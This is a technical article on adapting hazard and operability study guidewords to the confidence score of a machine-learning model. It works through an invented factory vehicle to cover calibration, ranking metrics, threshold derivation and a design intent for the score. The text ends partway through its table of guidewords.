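# Applying hazard-study guidewords to a machine-learning confidence score

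## Hazard and operability studies and confidence scores

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team looks for problems in a design, usually before anyone builds it. The team takes the system one piece at a time, writes down what that piece should do, and applies a fixed list of guidewords, such as no, more, less, reverse and late. Each guideword suggests a way the piece could depart from its purpose, and the team asks what could cause the departure and what would follow from it. Chemical engineers developed the method for pipes, pumps and tanks, but the same questions apply to a confidence score, the number that a learned model (a program fitted to examples instead of written rule by rule) gives with an answer. People and other programs read this number as the probability that the answer is right.

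### Origins at ICI

The method comes from the British chemical company ICI. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, ICI had examined its own design reviews and found that their quality depended too heavily on who was on the team. ICI also had a commercial reason, because it was scaling up its plants fast. Crawley (2018) recalls in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that one plant took about three years to reach full capacity and that the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up.

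Crawley dates the beginnings of HAZOP to 1964, when ICI applied Method Study, a factory technique for questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes how three people met three days a week for four months to do this. The first trial of the fully developed method was in 1968, on a boiler plant, so accounts of when HAZOP "started" differ by a few years. Lawley published the first description in 1974, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, and the Institute of Chemical Engineers ran the first course outside ICI that year. The course filled up shortly after the disaster at the Flixborough chemical works, in which 28 people died.

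### The study, step by step

The first step is to divide the system into nodes, the points at which the study will examine it, such as the stretch of pipe between a storage tank and a reactor. For each node the team needs the design intent. The international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), defines this as the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies. A usable intent includes numbers. In ASEMS's example of refuelling a ship at sea, the intent is to move fuel from a tanker to the ship's tank with the installed pump, under normal conditions of 500 litres per minute and at most 3 bar of gauge pressure at the pump outlet.

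The quantities in such a statement (flow, pressure, temperature, level) are the parameters. IEC calls a node a "part" and a parameter a "property", but the procedure is the same. The study leader combines a guideword with one parameter to make a deviation, such as "no flow" from No and flow. The first edition of the IEC standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), defines a deviation as a "departure from the design intent", so the intent has to come first. Nobody can call a flow too high without a statement of what it should be.

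The team then fills in a row of the worksheet with the deviation's possible causes, its consequences and the safeguards, meaning anything that prevents the deviation, detects it or limits its consequences. Where the safeguards seem inadequate, the team agrees on an action and names somebody to carry it out.

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, reproduces a "no flow" row from Trevor Kletz, an ICI engineer who wrote a short introduction to the method. Pumps move hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank, and it then goes on to a reactor. One cause of no flow is that the storage area has no hydrocarbon. The reactor then loses its feed, and polymer forms in a heat exchanger. Kletz lists two actions, which are to ensure that the plant has good communication with the storage area and to fit a low-level alarm to the settling tank. A second cause is a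 failed transfer pump, perhaps from a motor fault, a loss of power or a corroded impeller. The consequence is the same, and the alarm covers this cause too because it responds to a low tank level whatever the reason.

ASEMS's refuelling sheet has a column for safeguards, which Kletz's fragment lacks. The first cause listed for "no flow" is a closed manual valve at the pump inlet. The pump would then run dry, which could damage it, leak fuel into the sea and, if something ignites the fuel, start a fire. The existing safeguards are the operators' training and a local stop button for a pump that leaks or gets noisy. Both rely on a person noticing in time. The recommended action is a cut-out that stops a dry pump automatically.

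According to Pumfrey, about six people do this work. They include the engineers who designed the plant, those who will commission it, those who will run and maintain it, and at least one expert from outside the project. A leader runs the sessions and a recorder writes the worksheet. Crawley says the leader may challenge a comment but must not supply the answer, even after seeing the same failure elsewhere, because doing so can demotivate the team.

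### The guidewords

IEC lists seven basic guidewords and four more for time and order. In the table, the plant interpretations of the basic seven follow Pumfrey, and those of the other four are only illustrations.

| Guideword | Meaning in the standard | A reading for process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No (or Not) | The design intent fails completely | No forward flow |
| More | A quantity goes up | Higher pressure, flow rate or temperature |
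| Less | A quantity goes down | Lower pressure, flow rate or temperature |
| As well as | Something extra comes with the intended result | Air, water or oil in the flow |
| Part of | Only some of the intended result arrives | One component of a mixture is missing |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intent | Flow runs backwards |
| Other than | Something else takes the place of the intent | The plant is in start-up or maintenance |
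| Early | Too soon by the clock | A valve opens ten minutes ahead of schedule |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The same valve opens ten minutes behind |
| Before | Too soon in a sequence | The reagent goes in ahead of the solvent |
| After | Too late in a sequence | The stirrer starts once the reaction is over |

Some cells stay empty in a grid of guidewords and parameters. In the student grid in *HAZOP* (Borrelli, 2015), flow has entries under all seven guidewords, while temperature has entries only under high and low. IEC expects such gaps and has the leader choose the sensible pairs beforehand. Crawley recalls that when leaders skipped this step in the 1980s, they wasted the team's time by reading out every combination, including the meaningless ones. A leader may also make the opposite mistake and remove a pair that only sounds odd. "Reverse flow" may sound as meaningless as "reverse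 temperature", but it happens when fuel siphons back out of a hose that a ship's crew has just disconnected.

The word "operability" in the name covers deviations that injure nobody. IEC gives the method the objectives of finding risks and finding the causes of disturbances in operation, including those likely to lead to products that fail their specification. The history explains why both are included, since the owner of the two ICI plants that Crawley mentions was disappointed that they failed to run properly. Including both is also useful in practice, because a team that looked only for harm could recommend shutting the plant down at every small irregularity, and no row of its worksheet would record the shutdowns as a problem.

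### From pipes to data flows

Pumfrey points out that most safety techniques start with a component and the ways it breaks, whereas HAZOP starts with what flows between components. This made it a natural candidate for software, which has no parts that wear out. A data link carries a message from a source to a destination much as a pipe carries material.

Extending hazard and operability studies to computer systems took some time. ICI had a method for its control computers, CHAZOP, but it was a checklist drawn from a database of past incidents, and Pumfrey judges it unsuitable for analysing computer systems in general. Outside ICI, J. V. Earthy proposed in 1992 to study the interfaces and data flows of a computer system, but did not say which guidewords to use. Soon afterwards, Burns and Pitblado proposed the guidewords No, More, Less and Wrong for signals and actions. The 2016 edition of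 the IEC standard includes data and software in the "material" of a study and allows a single signal to be treated as a part.

Pumfrey's own contribution was SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which he developed at the University of York, mostly between 1994 and 1996. He was unsure whether a team could interpret the chemical guidewords sensibly for software, so he built new ones from research on how computers fail. SHARD treats each transmission of information as a service, which should deliver a certain value at a certain time. Five prompts cover the ways in which it can go wrong:

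- Omission: no message comes.
- Commission: a message comes when there should be none.
- Early: the message comes too soon, by the clock or relative to other events.
- Late: the message comes after it should have.
- Value: the message comes, and its content is wrong.

An earlier version had six prompts because it split wrong values into coarse ones, which the receiver can detect, and subtle ones, which it cannot. While analysing a computer-assisted braking system, Pumfrey found that the same distinction applies to missing and mistimed messages, so he moved detection into its own worksheet column. The distinction matters for confidence scores because a program can reject a probability of 1.7 as invalid, but it cannot tell from the value alone that a score of 0.97 should have been 0.70.

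SHARD also covers deviations that change form as they pass from one function to another. For example, an omission can become a wrong value. Suppose one function stops sending sensor readings, so a data store keeps its last entry. A later function calculates correctly from that entry, but its output is wrong because the entry is out of date. To keep track of such chains, Pumfrey has the team work back from the system's outputs towards its inputs, so that they have already recorded the external effect when they reach an internal flow.

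There is limited but encouraging evidence that the method is worth the effort. The braking study covered 73 deviations on nine data flows and took two researchers about 300 hours, much of it spent redoing the analysis as the design changed. In a trial at British Aerospace Airbus, the analysis found a problem that the project's own team had missed until rig testing. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey, who invented the technique, warns that this one lucky find distorts the figure, and claims only that SHARD costs about as much as comparable methods.

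### Where confidence scores come from

A hypothetical factory vehicle has a camera and a learned model that decides whether the path ahead is clear. All figures given for the vehicle are also invented. The model answers "clear" or "blocked" and gives a confidence score with each answer. Engineers can calculate this score by several methods, and these methods fail in different ways.

The commonest source is the softmax function at the end of a neural network. The network produces one raw number $z_i$ for each possible answer, and softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

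$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw numbers are 2 for "clear" and 0 for "blocked", the score for "clear" is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. The formula produces scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 for any scene, even one unlike anything in the training data. It does not ensure that 88% of answers with a score of 0.88 are right. Engineers therefore often add a calibration map, a function fitted on past data that turns the model's raw output into a probability.

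Another option is a separate confidence model. Engineers collect past answers from the main model, mark each as right or wrong, and train a second model to predict the mark. This directly targets what they want to estimate, whether an answer is right, but it adds a second learned component that needs its own training data and makes its own mistakes.

A confidence score can also come from agreement between models. The vehicle might run ten models that engineers trained separately, and if nine of them output "clear", the score is 0.9. But the engineers may have trained all ten on the same pictures. If none of those pictures showed a pane of glass, all ten models may fail to detect one and output "clear", which gives a score of 1.0.

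A user can also get a confidence score from a language model by asking for a percentage along with the answer. The model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its reply, as a likely continuation of the text. Such numbers may or may not track the model's accuracy, and the only way to find out is to compare them with a record of right and wrong answers.

### Calibration, ranking and distribution shift

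A confidence score can easily have good calibration but poor ranking, or the reverse. A model is calibrated if, among answers with a score of $s$, the fraction that are right is $s$. Ranking is how well the score orders right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values.

Suppose the vehicle's model answers "clear" ten times and is right eight times. If it gives all ten answers a score of 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated on this sample, because 80% of the answers are right. But the scores don't help find the two mistakes, because they don't rank the wrong answers below the right ones.

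Now suppose that it gives 0.99 to each of the eight right answers and 0.97 to each of the two wrong ones. The ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.98 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but the scores are poorly calibrated. An engineer who read 0.97 as a probability would be misled into expecting about three errors in a hundred such answers, when here both were errors. The scores can still be useful to someone who chooses the threshold by looking at past results.

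Both properties depend on the data as well as the model. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it receives in use. For example, the vehicle's model may have been fitted on pictures of a dry floor and then be used on a wet one that reflects the ceiling lamps. It will still produce scores in the usual range, but the engineers' checks on the dry floor may no longer hold. The shift goes in the worksheet's cause column as a possible cause of a bad score, and the deviation is what the score does as a result.

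### Why the score can serve as a parameter

A hazard study can cover only the model's answers if nothing acts on the confidence score. In many systems, however, a part or person does act on it, and this is called the score's consumer. The vehicle has a gate, a consumer that lets an action through only when the score passes a threshold. If the score for "clear" is high enough, the vehicle drives on. Otherwise, it stops.

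With an illustrative gate of 0.90, the vehicle's response to the ten "clear" answers depends on their confidence scores. If every score is 0.80, the vehicle stops ten times, eight of them needlessly because the path was clear. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.97, it drives on ten times, including two wrong goes, in which it proceeds on a false "clear". The model gave the same ten answers in both cases, eight of them correct, so an accuracy test would return 80% both times and would not distinguish a vehicle that hardly moves from one that drives at obstacles. Only the score passed from the model to the gate differs, so the score needs its own design intent and worksheet, as the flow in a pipe does.

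## Stating what the confidence score is meant to do

A design intent such as "the score shows how sure the model is" would be useless in a study, because any number is consistent with it. The design intent for a confidence score needs terms as definite as the flow and pressure figures in the refuelling example. Many of these terms depend on things outside the model, such as the vehicle's brakes and how serious a collision would be.

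### What the statement has to name

A score of 0.99 is the probability of some event, and the intent has to define that event. "The path is clear" doesn't specify how much floor it covers, at what moment, or whether a loose cable counts. In the invented factory, painted lines divide each aisle into stretches 3 metres long. The event is that the next stretch holds no object taller than 5 centimetres when the camera takes its picture. The people who mark past answers as right or wrong must use the same definition. If they looked only for pallets, the calibration map will give the probability that there is no pallet.

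The event whose probability the score gives also depends on the answer. A score of 0.99 on the answer "blocked" means a 0.99 probability that the stretch is *not* clear. The vehicle stops for "blocked" whatever the score, so the design intent covers only the scores on "clear" answers.

A probability is a share of some set of cases, so the intent must specify which cases. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) already does this for the whole machine by dividing the claim that a system is safe into one claim for operation inside a defined context and another for operation outside it. The same division works for a score. The score should be calibrated inside the stated conditions, but it carries no guarantee outside them, where the vehicle's safety has to rest on something else. The conditions here are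 the dry, lit aisles of one building while they are closed to pedestrians.

The next element is the consumer of the score, which here is the gate. The gate only compares the score with a threshold, so a small error matters a good deal when the score is near the threshold and very little otherwise.

The intent must also state how soon the score must reach the gate and how long the gate may use it. Both times run from the picture, because a score that took 0.4 seconds to calculate is already 0.4 seconds old when it arrives. The vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, takes one picture for each stretch from 3 metres away, and needs 2 metres to stop. It can travel for 1 metre, or 0.5 seconds, before it is too late to stop short of the stretch, so the score must reach the gate within 0.5 seconds. The score expires after 2 seconds, because another vehicle could set down a pallet in the stretch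 as soon as that. A vehicle on schedule enters the stretch after 1.5 seconds, and from then on the traffic system keeps other vehicles out. If it is delayed by a second before entering, it needs a new picture.

### Where to put the node

The confidence score changes on its way from the model to the gate, and a team could examine it at several points. At the raw output, the design intent can require only that the score be between 0 and 1, arrive on time, and tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The last requirement is often hard to meet. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, point out that the usual raw score is the largest softmax output, so it tends to be high for wrong answers too. In their image classifier, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped considerably.

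After the calibration map, the intent can require the score to be a probability. This node also helps to locate faults. If the map always turns a higher raw output into a higher score, it cannot change the ranking, as Corbière and colleagues point out for temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by a constant before the softmax step. A poor ranking at this node therefore comes from the model, while scores in the right order with the wrong values suggest a fault in the map.

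Many machines process the score further, through tracking, which combines successive pictures of the same scene, or fusion, which combines different sensors. Either can make a calibrated score miscalibrated. Suppose a vehicle took three pictures of a stretch and the model gave each a calibrated score of 0.90 for "clear", which is odds of 9 to 1. A tracker that starts from even odds and treats the pictures as independent multiplies the three odds, which gives 729 to 1, or a score of 0.9986. But if the model's mistakes come from glass doors, the same door may cause the same mistake in all three pictures, and the stretch may still be clear only 90% of the time. Tracking and fusion also take time. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), a specification for sensors that protect people, has separate clauses on the information and the response time of a sensor system after fusion.

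The main node should be the point where the consumer reads the score, because the machine acts on the value read there. Faults further upstream go in the worksheet as causes. This fits Pumfrey's practice of working back from a system's outputs. The example vehicle has no tracking or fusion, so its node is the link between the calibration map and the gate.

### Deriving the gate's threshold

The gate's threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the stretch is clear, $L$ the cost of a wrong go and $c$ the cost of a needless stop. Suppose that driving on when the stretch is clear costs nothing, and neither does stopping when it is blocked. Driving on then has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, and stopping has an expected cost of $pc$. The vehicle should proceed when

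$$(1-p)L < pc, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+c}.$$

If a wrong go does as much harm as 50 needless stops, the threshold is 50/51, or 0.980. This replaces the 0.90 used earlier for illustration. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula that also allows for losses or gains from right decisions, and it reduces to the one used here when those are zero. The paper also proves that no rule using the score alone can do better on average than calibrating the score and applying this threshold.

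The invented record of the vehicle's last 100,000 "clear" answers is as follows.

| Score | "Clear" answers | Wrong | Share right | Gate at 0.980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 80,000 | 80 | 0.999 | Go |
| 0.99 | 15,000 | 150 | 0.99 | Go |
| 0.90 | 4,000 | 400 | 0.90 | Stop |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.60 | Stop |
| All | 100,000 | 1,030 | 0.9897 | |

The gate passes the first two groups, which contain 230 wrong goes. It stops the vehicle for the other 5,000 answers. In 800 of these cases the stretch was blocked, and the other 4,200 are needless stops. If each wrong go counts as 50 needless stops, the total is 230 × 50 + 4,200, or 15,700 needless stops. The total would rise to 32,100 if the gate also passed the 0.90 group, and to 23,050 if it passed only the 0.999 group.

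The team doesn't need exact values for $L$ and $c$. With these four scores, any ratio of $L$ to $c$ between 9 and 99 leads to the same decisions. But the condition that keeps people out of the aisles matters a lot, because if a wrong go could injure someone, $L$ might be thousands of times $c$. Above a ratio of 999, even a score of 0.999 is too low, so the vehicle would never move. The engineers would then need a better model or another sensor, since no choice of threshold could help.

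### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

The threshold assumes that the gate can read the score as a probability. In symbols, a score $S$ is calibrated if

$$P(\text{right} \mid S = s) = s$$

for every value $s$ that the score takes. The usual summary of departures from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An engineer sorts the answers into groups by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps:

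$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average confidence score. In the vehicle's record, $\text{acc}_b$ equals $\text{conf}_b$ in every group, so the ECE is 0.

Ranking needs another measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

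$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{right}} > S_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{right}} = S_{\text{wrong}})$$

The record has 98,970 right answers and 1,030 wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives about 101.9 million pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 89.2 million of them, and the two tie in 10.3 million. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.926. A score unrelated to correctness would give 0.5.

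As in the earlier example with ten answers, either measure can look good while the vehicle performs badly. If every answer had a score of 0.9897, the ECE would stay at 0, but the gate would pass all 1,030 wrong answers. With scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 for the four groups, the AUROC would stay at 0.926, but the vehicle would stand still all day.

AUROC can also make a confidence score look more useful than it is when mistakes are rare. The example vehicle's score has an AUROC of 0.926, yet only 16% of the vehicle's stops prevent a wrong go. Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, cautions that AUROC is sensitive to imbalance and also reports the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. This second measure reflects what share of the low-scoring answers are wrong as the cutoff for a low score changes. On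 a set of small clothing pictures, two networks had almost the same AUROC, 0.919 and 0.920, but scored 0.47 and 0.62 on the second measure. Some of that difference may come from the networks making different numbers of mistakes, since the second measure tends to rise with the error rate.

Neither ECE nor AUROC accounts for when a score arrives. Engineers calculate both from stored pairs of scores and outcomes, so a score that reached the gate too late to use counts the same as one that arrived on time.

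### Errors near the threshold and in subgroups

ECE can be low even when scores near the threshold are poorly calibrated, because it weights each group's gap by the number of answers in the group. Suppose the vehicle's record contained another 1,000 "clear" answers with a score of 0.985, of which only 885 were right. The ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.001, which most engineers would consider excellent. But the gate passes these answers, so the number of wrong goes would rise by 115, or 50%.

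*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure suited to gates, called cutoff calibration error. It is calculated over ranges of scores, such as everything above 0.980. For each range, one adds up the differences between outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and score, then divides the total by the number of answers in the whole record. The cutoff calibration error, $\delta$, is the largest result, ignoring sign, over all possible ranges. The average error within a range can still be as large as $\delta$ divided by the share of answers in that range. A $\delta$ of 0.001 thus permits an average error of 0.1 in a range that holds 1% of the answers, as in the example above.

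The measure bounds how much decisions could improve through recalibration that keeps the scores in order. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, when the losses from the two mistakes are scaled to add up to one, such recalibration could reduce the expected loss per decision by at most $2\delta$. ECE provides a stronger guarantee, which also covers recalibrations that change the order, but it is much harder to estimate.

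To apply the idea to a single gate, the team can compare the number of wrong goes implied by the scores it passed with the number that happened. In the base record, the scores imply 80,000 × 0.001 + 15,000 × 0.01 = 230 wrong goes, which matches the count. With the additional 1,000 answers, they imply 245, but the count is 345.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that miscalibration adds to the cost of decisions only when the score and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra cost per answer is then $L+c$ times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. If answers with a score of 0.90 were really right 95% of the time, the vehicle would still be right to stop. If answers with a score of 0.99 were right only 97% of the time, driving on would cost more than stopping, by about half the cost of a needless stop per answer.

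A score can be calibrated at every value and still lead to the wrong decision at the gate, because calibration averages over all answers with the same score. Suppose 1,500 of the 15,000 answers with a score of 0.99 come from an aisle with glass doors, and 105 of the group's 150 mistakes happen there. The whole group is right 99% of the time, matching the score, but the answers from the glass aisle are right only 93% of the time. The vehicle should stop there, because if each mistake counts as 50 needless stops, going ahead is equivalent to 105 × 50, or 5,250, needless stops, while stopping every time causes 1,395.

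Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, because the answers from the glass aisle have the same score as the rest. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term grouping loss for the variation in true probability among cases with the same score. Reducing it requires information besides the score, such as which aisle the vehicle is in. The design intent should therefore list the subgroups in which the score must be reliable, based on what the team knows about the site.

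### Estimating calibration from a finite record

The base record differs from real data because its number of wrong answers matches the scores exactly. In a real sample that number would vary by chance, and any mismatch would count towards the ECE. For example, if 100 answers each have a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99, one is wrong on average, but a particular sample may contain none or three. The average gap between the score and the observed accuracy is about 0.007, although the true calibration error is zero. That gap is close to the 0.0096 difference between a score of 0.99 and the gate's threshold.

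In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) took scores from 176 real two-class models and drew new outcomes for them from known probabilities, so that they knew the true calibration error. Most of the methods that fit and evaluate on the same answers, as ordinary ECE does, overestimated this error in 69% to 98% of trials. The bias also changes with the amount of data, so an engineer who compares two ECE values should at least use samples of equal size. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports simulations in which the bias was worse for better-calibrated models.

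As an alternative, Berta and colleagues propose training a small model to correct the scores on one part of the data, then measuring on another part how much the correction helps. This method needs no groups and can separate overconfidence from underconfidence, which is useful when one mistake is 50 times as serious as the other. But on average it underestimates the true error, so a low result is weak evidence that a score is safe to use. For two-class models, an ordinary ECE with equal numbers of answers in each group estimated the average gap about as well as their default method. The case for replacing ECE is stronger for models with more than two possible answers.

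Grouping can also conceal errors. Suppose a group contains 1,000 answers with a score of 0.97, of which 990 are right, and 1,000 with a score of 0.99, of which 970 are right. The average score and the share right are both 0.98, so the gap is zero, yet the gate stops the vehicle for the answers that are right more often and passes the others. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) avoids groups by sorting the answers by score and comparing neighbours. The method subtracts each answer's score from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), multiplies the differences for adjacent answers, and averages the products. If the scores in some region are too high, neighbouring differences tend to be negative together, so their products are positive on average. If the scores are calibrated, the products average out to zero.

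No method works for every possible model, though. If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, almost every score occurs only once in the record, and a single right or wrong answer is little evidence of the probability at that score. In Chatterjee and Barber's version of this result, the worst-case error stays above a fixed amount however large the sample. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gets guaranteed upper limits on the calibration error by assuming that accuracy doesn't vary sharply with the score, or by adding a little random noise to the scores so that it can't. The method still needs about ten million answers to certify the error to within one or two hundredths. The noise, on a scale of about 0.016, barely affected the ranking in the paper's tests, but it would often push a score of 0.99 below the example vehicle's threshold.

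A simpler solution for a gate is to let the calibration map produce only a few distinct scores. Rossellini and colleagues prove that any calibration method that drives the ECE towards zero whatever the data must in effect do this. The vehicle's map has four outputs, and the team can count correct and wrong answers at each. For 15,000 answers with a score of 0.99, the 95% margin of error on the observed share of correct answers is about 0.0016 either way. For 1,000 answers, it is about 0.006. But answers with different chances of being correct then share a score, which can worsen the ranking. Ciosek and colleagues warn that performance is likely to suffer when engineers add such grouping to a model after training.

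### The finished design intent

The last element is the tolerated error, which should be small enough to keep the gate's decisions right and large enough for the team to detect in its data. For answers with a score of 0.99, accuracy may fall to 98.5%, which is still above the threshold and which the team can distinguish from 99% with 15,000 answers. The 0.999 group needs a stricter limit because it is so large. If its accuracy fell to 98.5%, "go" would still be the right decision for the group, but the number of wrong "go" decisions would rise from 80 to 1,200. The 0.90 group has an upper limit because, if its accuracy were above 98%, the vehicle would be stopping when it should drive on.

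The design intent for the vehicle, with every figure invented, then reads as follows.

| Element | Design intent for the score on a "clear" answer |
|---|---|
| Node | The link from the calibration map to the gate |
| Event | The next 3-metre stretch holds no object taller than 5 cm when the camera takes the picture |
| Population and conditions | All "clear" answers in the dry, lit aisles of this building while they are closed to people on foot |
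| Consumer | The gate, which lets the vehicle proceed if the score exceeds 0.980 |
| Form | One of the values 0.999, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, with the number of the stretch and the time of the picture |
| Arrival | Within 0.5 seconds of the picture |
| Validity | Until 2 seconds after the picture |
| Calibration | Over the last 100,000 "clear" answers, at least 99.8% right at 0.999, at least 98.5% right at 0.99, and at most 98% right at 0.90 |
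| Subgroups | At least 98% right at 0.99 in each aisle, including the one with glass doors |
| Ranking | A higher score goes with a higher share of right answers, and AUROC is at least 0.90 |

The 0.60 group has no calibration limit of its own. Its share of right answers would have to rise by 38 percentage points before the gate's decision to stop became wrong, and the ranking requirement would reveal the rise long before it got that large.

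## Choosing the guidewords and giving each a meaning

Once the team has written the design intent, it has to decide which guidewords to apply to the confidence score and what each one means. "More flow" needs little explanation, but "more confidence score" could mean that the scores are too high, that the gate receives two scores for one picture, or that each score has too many decimal places. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous driving, Hawkins says that the success of a study depends on how the team interprets the guidewords, and that there is little advice on how to do this.

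### Published adaptations

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, stay closest to the standard list. They study the sensors and learned models that a road vehicle uses to detect its surroundings. They return to the original HAZOP words because SHARD assumes simple flows, such as single numbers, and a camera image is much richer. In their version, No means the system misses a relevant object, More means it detects several objects that aren't there, and Other than means it puts an object in the wrong class. They drop Before and After because they care about what the vehicle's model of the scene contains, regardless of the order in which objects entered it.

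Molloy and McDermid also add Intermittent, for an object that the system detects, loses and detects again. One of their examples is the collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software changed its classification of her several times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road. A team might find such a fault under No, but Molloy and McDermid expect that a separate guideword makes finding it more likely.

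These meanings don't transfer directly to a confidence score, because they mostly describe the contents of a scene. Suppose a pallet blocks the next stretch and the model answers "clear" with a score of 0.60. Molloy and McDermid would class this as a No, because the model missed the pallet. But nothing is wrong with the score, since errors are common at 0.60 and the gate stops the vehicle.

Their worksheets also cover measured quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, where a team can easily confuse the two directions of an error. For cruise control, More distance means that the reported distance exceeds the real one, so the vehicle gets too close. For emergency braking, the worksheet lists braking too early as the consequence of the same error, but a system that overestimates the distance would brake too late.

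Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) extend the study to the inside of the model in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their method, HILLS, has three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the model's internal layers. They apply it to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a learned object detector to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" can result from a camera that sends no data. At the development level, "wrong label" means somebody mislabelled a training picture, which lowers the model's accuracy. Inside the model, "wrong extracting" means the layers that should pick out visual features fail to do so, perhaps because of badly chosen settings.

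For a study at the gate, the development process and the internal layers are places to look for causes. Mislabelled pictures, for example, can make scores too high. The guidewords are less useful here. In HILLS, More refers to a large amount of data. Qi and colleagues also add Wrong, Invalid, Incomplete, Perturbed and Incapable, but "wrong score" doesn't distinguish a score that is too high from one that is too low. That distinction matters because, for the example vehicle, a wrong go is 50 times as bad as a needless stop. SHARD's Value prompt has the same drawback, even though SHARD is well suited to single numbers like a score.

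HILLS also shows why a team should settle the meanings first. It links problems at different levels when they share a guideword, and Qi and colleagues concede that this fails when experts choose different words for the same cause.

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) treats confidence as a parameter. He works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, though his proposal does not necessarily reflect its policy. His example is a self-driving flatbed vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. He adds guidewords including Misinterpretation, Overconfidence and Drift, and one row of his worksheet pairs Overconfidence with the parameter Model Confidence.

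The deviation in that row is that the vehicle is overconfident about clearing an obstacle and attempts a risky manoeuvre. The consequences are a collision, damaged goods or a locked-out system. Chambers lists two causes, inadequate validation of the confidence scores and no measure of uncertainty. Both are things the developers failed to do, so the row doesn't explain how a score comes to be too high. The safeguards are human supervision and limits on where the vehicle may go, neither of which checks the score. He recommends techniques for explaining the scores and a route planner that takes uncertainty into account.

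### Neutral words or names of faults

Overconfidence names a fault, whereas More has no specific meaning until a team joins it to a parameter. Chambers wants a method that traditional engineers can use alongside AI specialists, and naming the fault can alert engineers who have never worked with learned models and may not know that they often give high scores to wrong answers. More might even mislead these engineers, since more confidence can sound like an improvement. Molloy and McDermid add Intermittent for a similar reason. None of these papers reports a trial in which teams used different lists on the same system, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

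A guideword that names a fault covers only that fault. In Chambers's worksheet, Overconfidence is the only guideword for Model Confidence. A team using it on the example vehicle would look for scores that are too high, but nothing would prompt them to ask about scores that are too low, wrong answers that score above right ones, or a score that never arrives. The team could add Underconfidence and other names, but someone would have to think of each fault first, and guidewords are meant to help people find faults they haven't thought of.

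Names also mix causes with effects. Drift, for example, is a change over time that may raise scores, lower them or leave them unchanged. Chambers gives drift a separate row with the parameter Algorithm State. If drift makes a model overconfident, the fault fits in two places on his worksheet, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

It seems best to use neutral guidewords and put the familiar names in their definitions, so that a team considering "More" sees that it includes overconfidence. Drift then goes in the cause column.

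There is little reason to shorten the list, because the work in a large study comes mainly from the number of parameters. Hawkins cites a study of an automated lane-centring system that applied seven guidewords to each of 24 functions and found 113 malfunctions. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts spent a year on a study of their whole field, which produced over 900 possible hazards. With a single parameter, ten guidewords give only ten deviations, so the team spends only a few minutes on a word that yields nothing.

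### The ten guidewords

The table gives each guideword one meaning for the score at the gate and a test to distinguish it from the guideword a team is most likely to confuse it with.

| Guideword | Meaning for the confidence score | Test against the nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| More | Fewer answers are right than the score implies (overconfidence) | Reverse: a new calibration map that keeps the order can correct More |
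| Less | More answers are right than the score implies (underconfidence) | No: both stop the vehicle, but with Less a number arrives |
| Reverse | Wrong answers score above right ones more often than the intent allows | More: no map that keeps the order can correct Reverse |
| Late | The score, or the calibration behind it, is too old when the gate uses it | No: with Late, a number arrives eventually |
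| No | The gate receives no number for a "clear" answer | Part of: with No, there is nothing to compare with the threshold |
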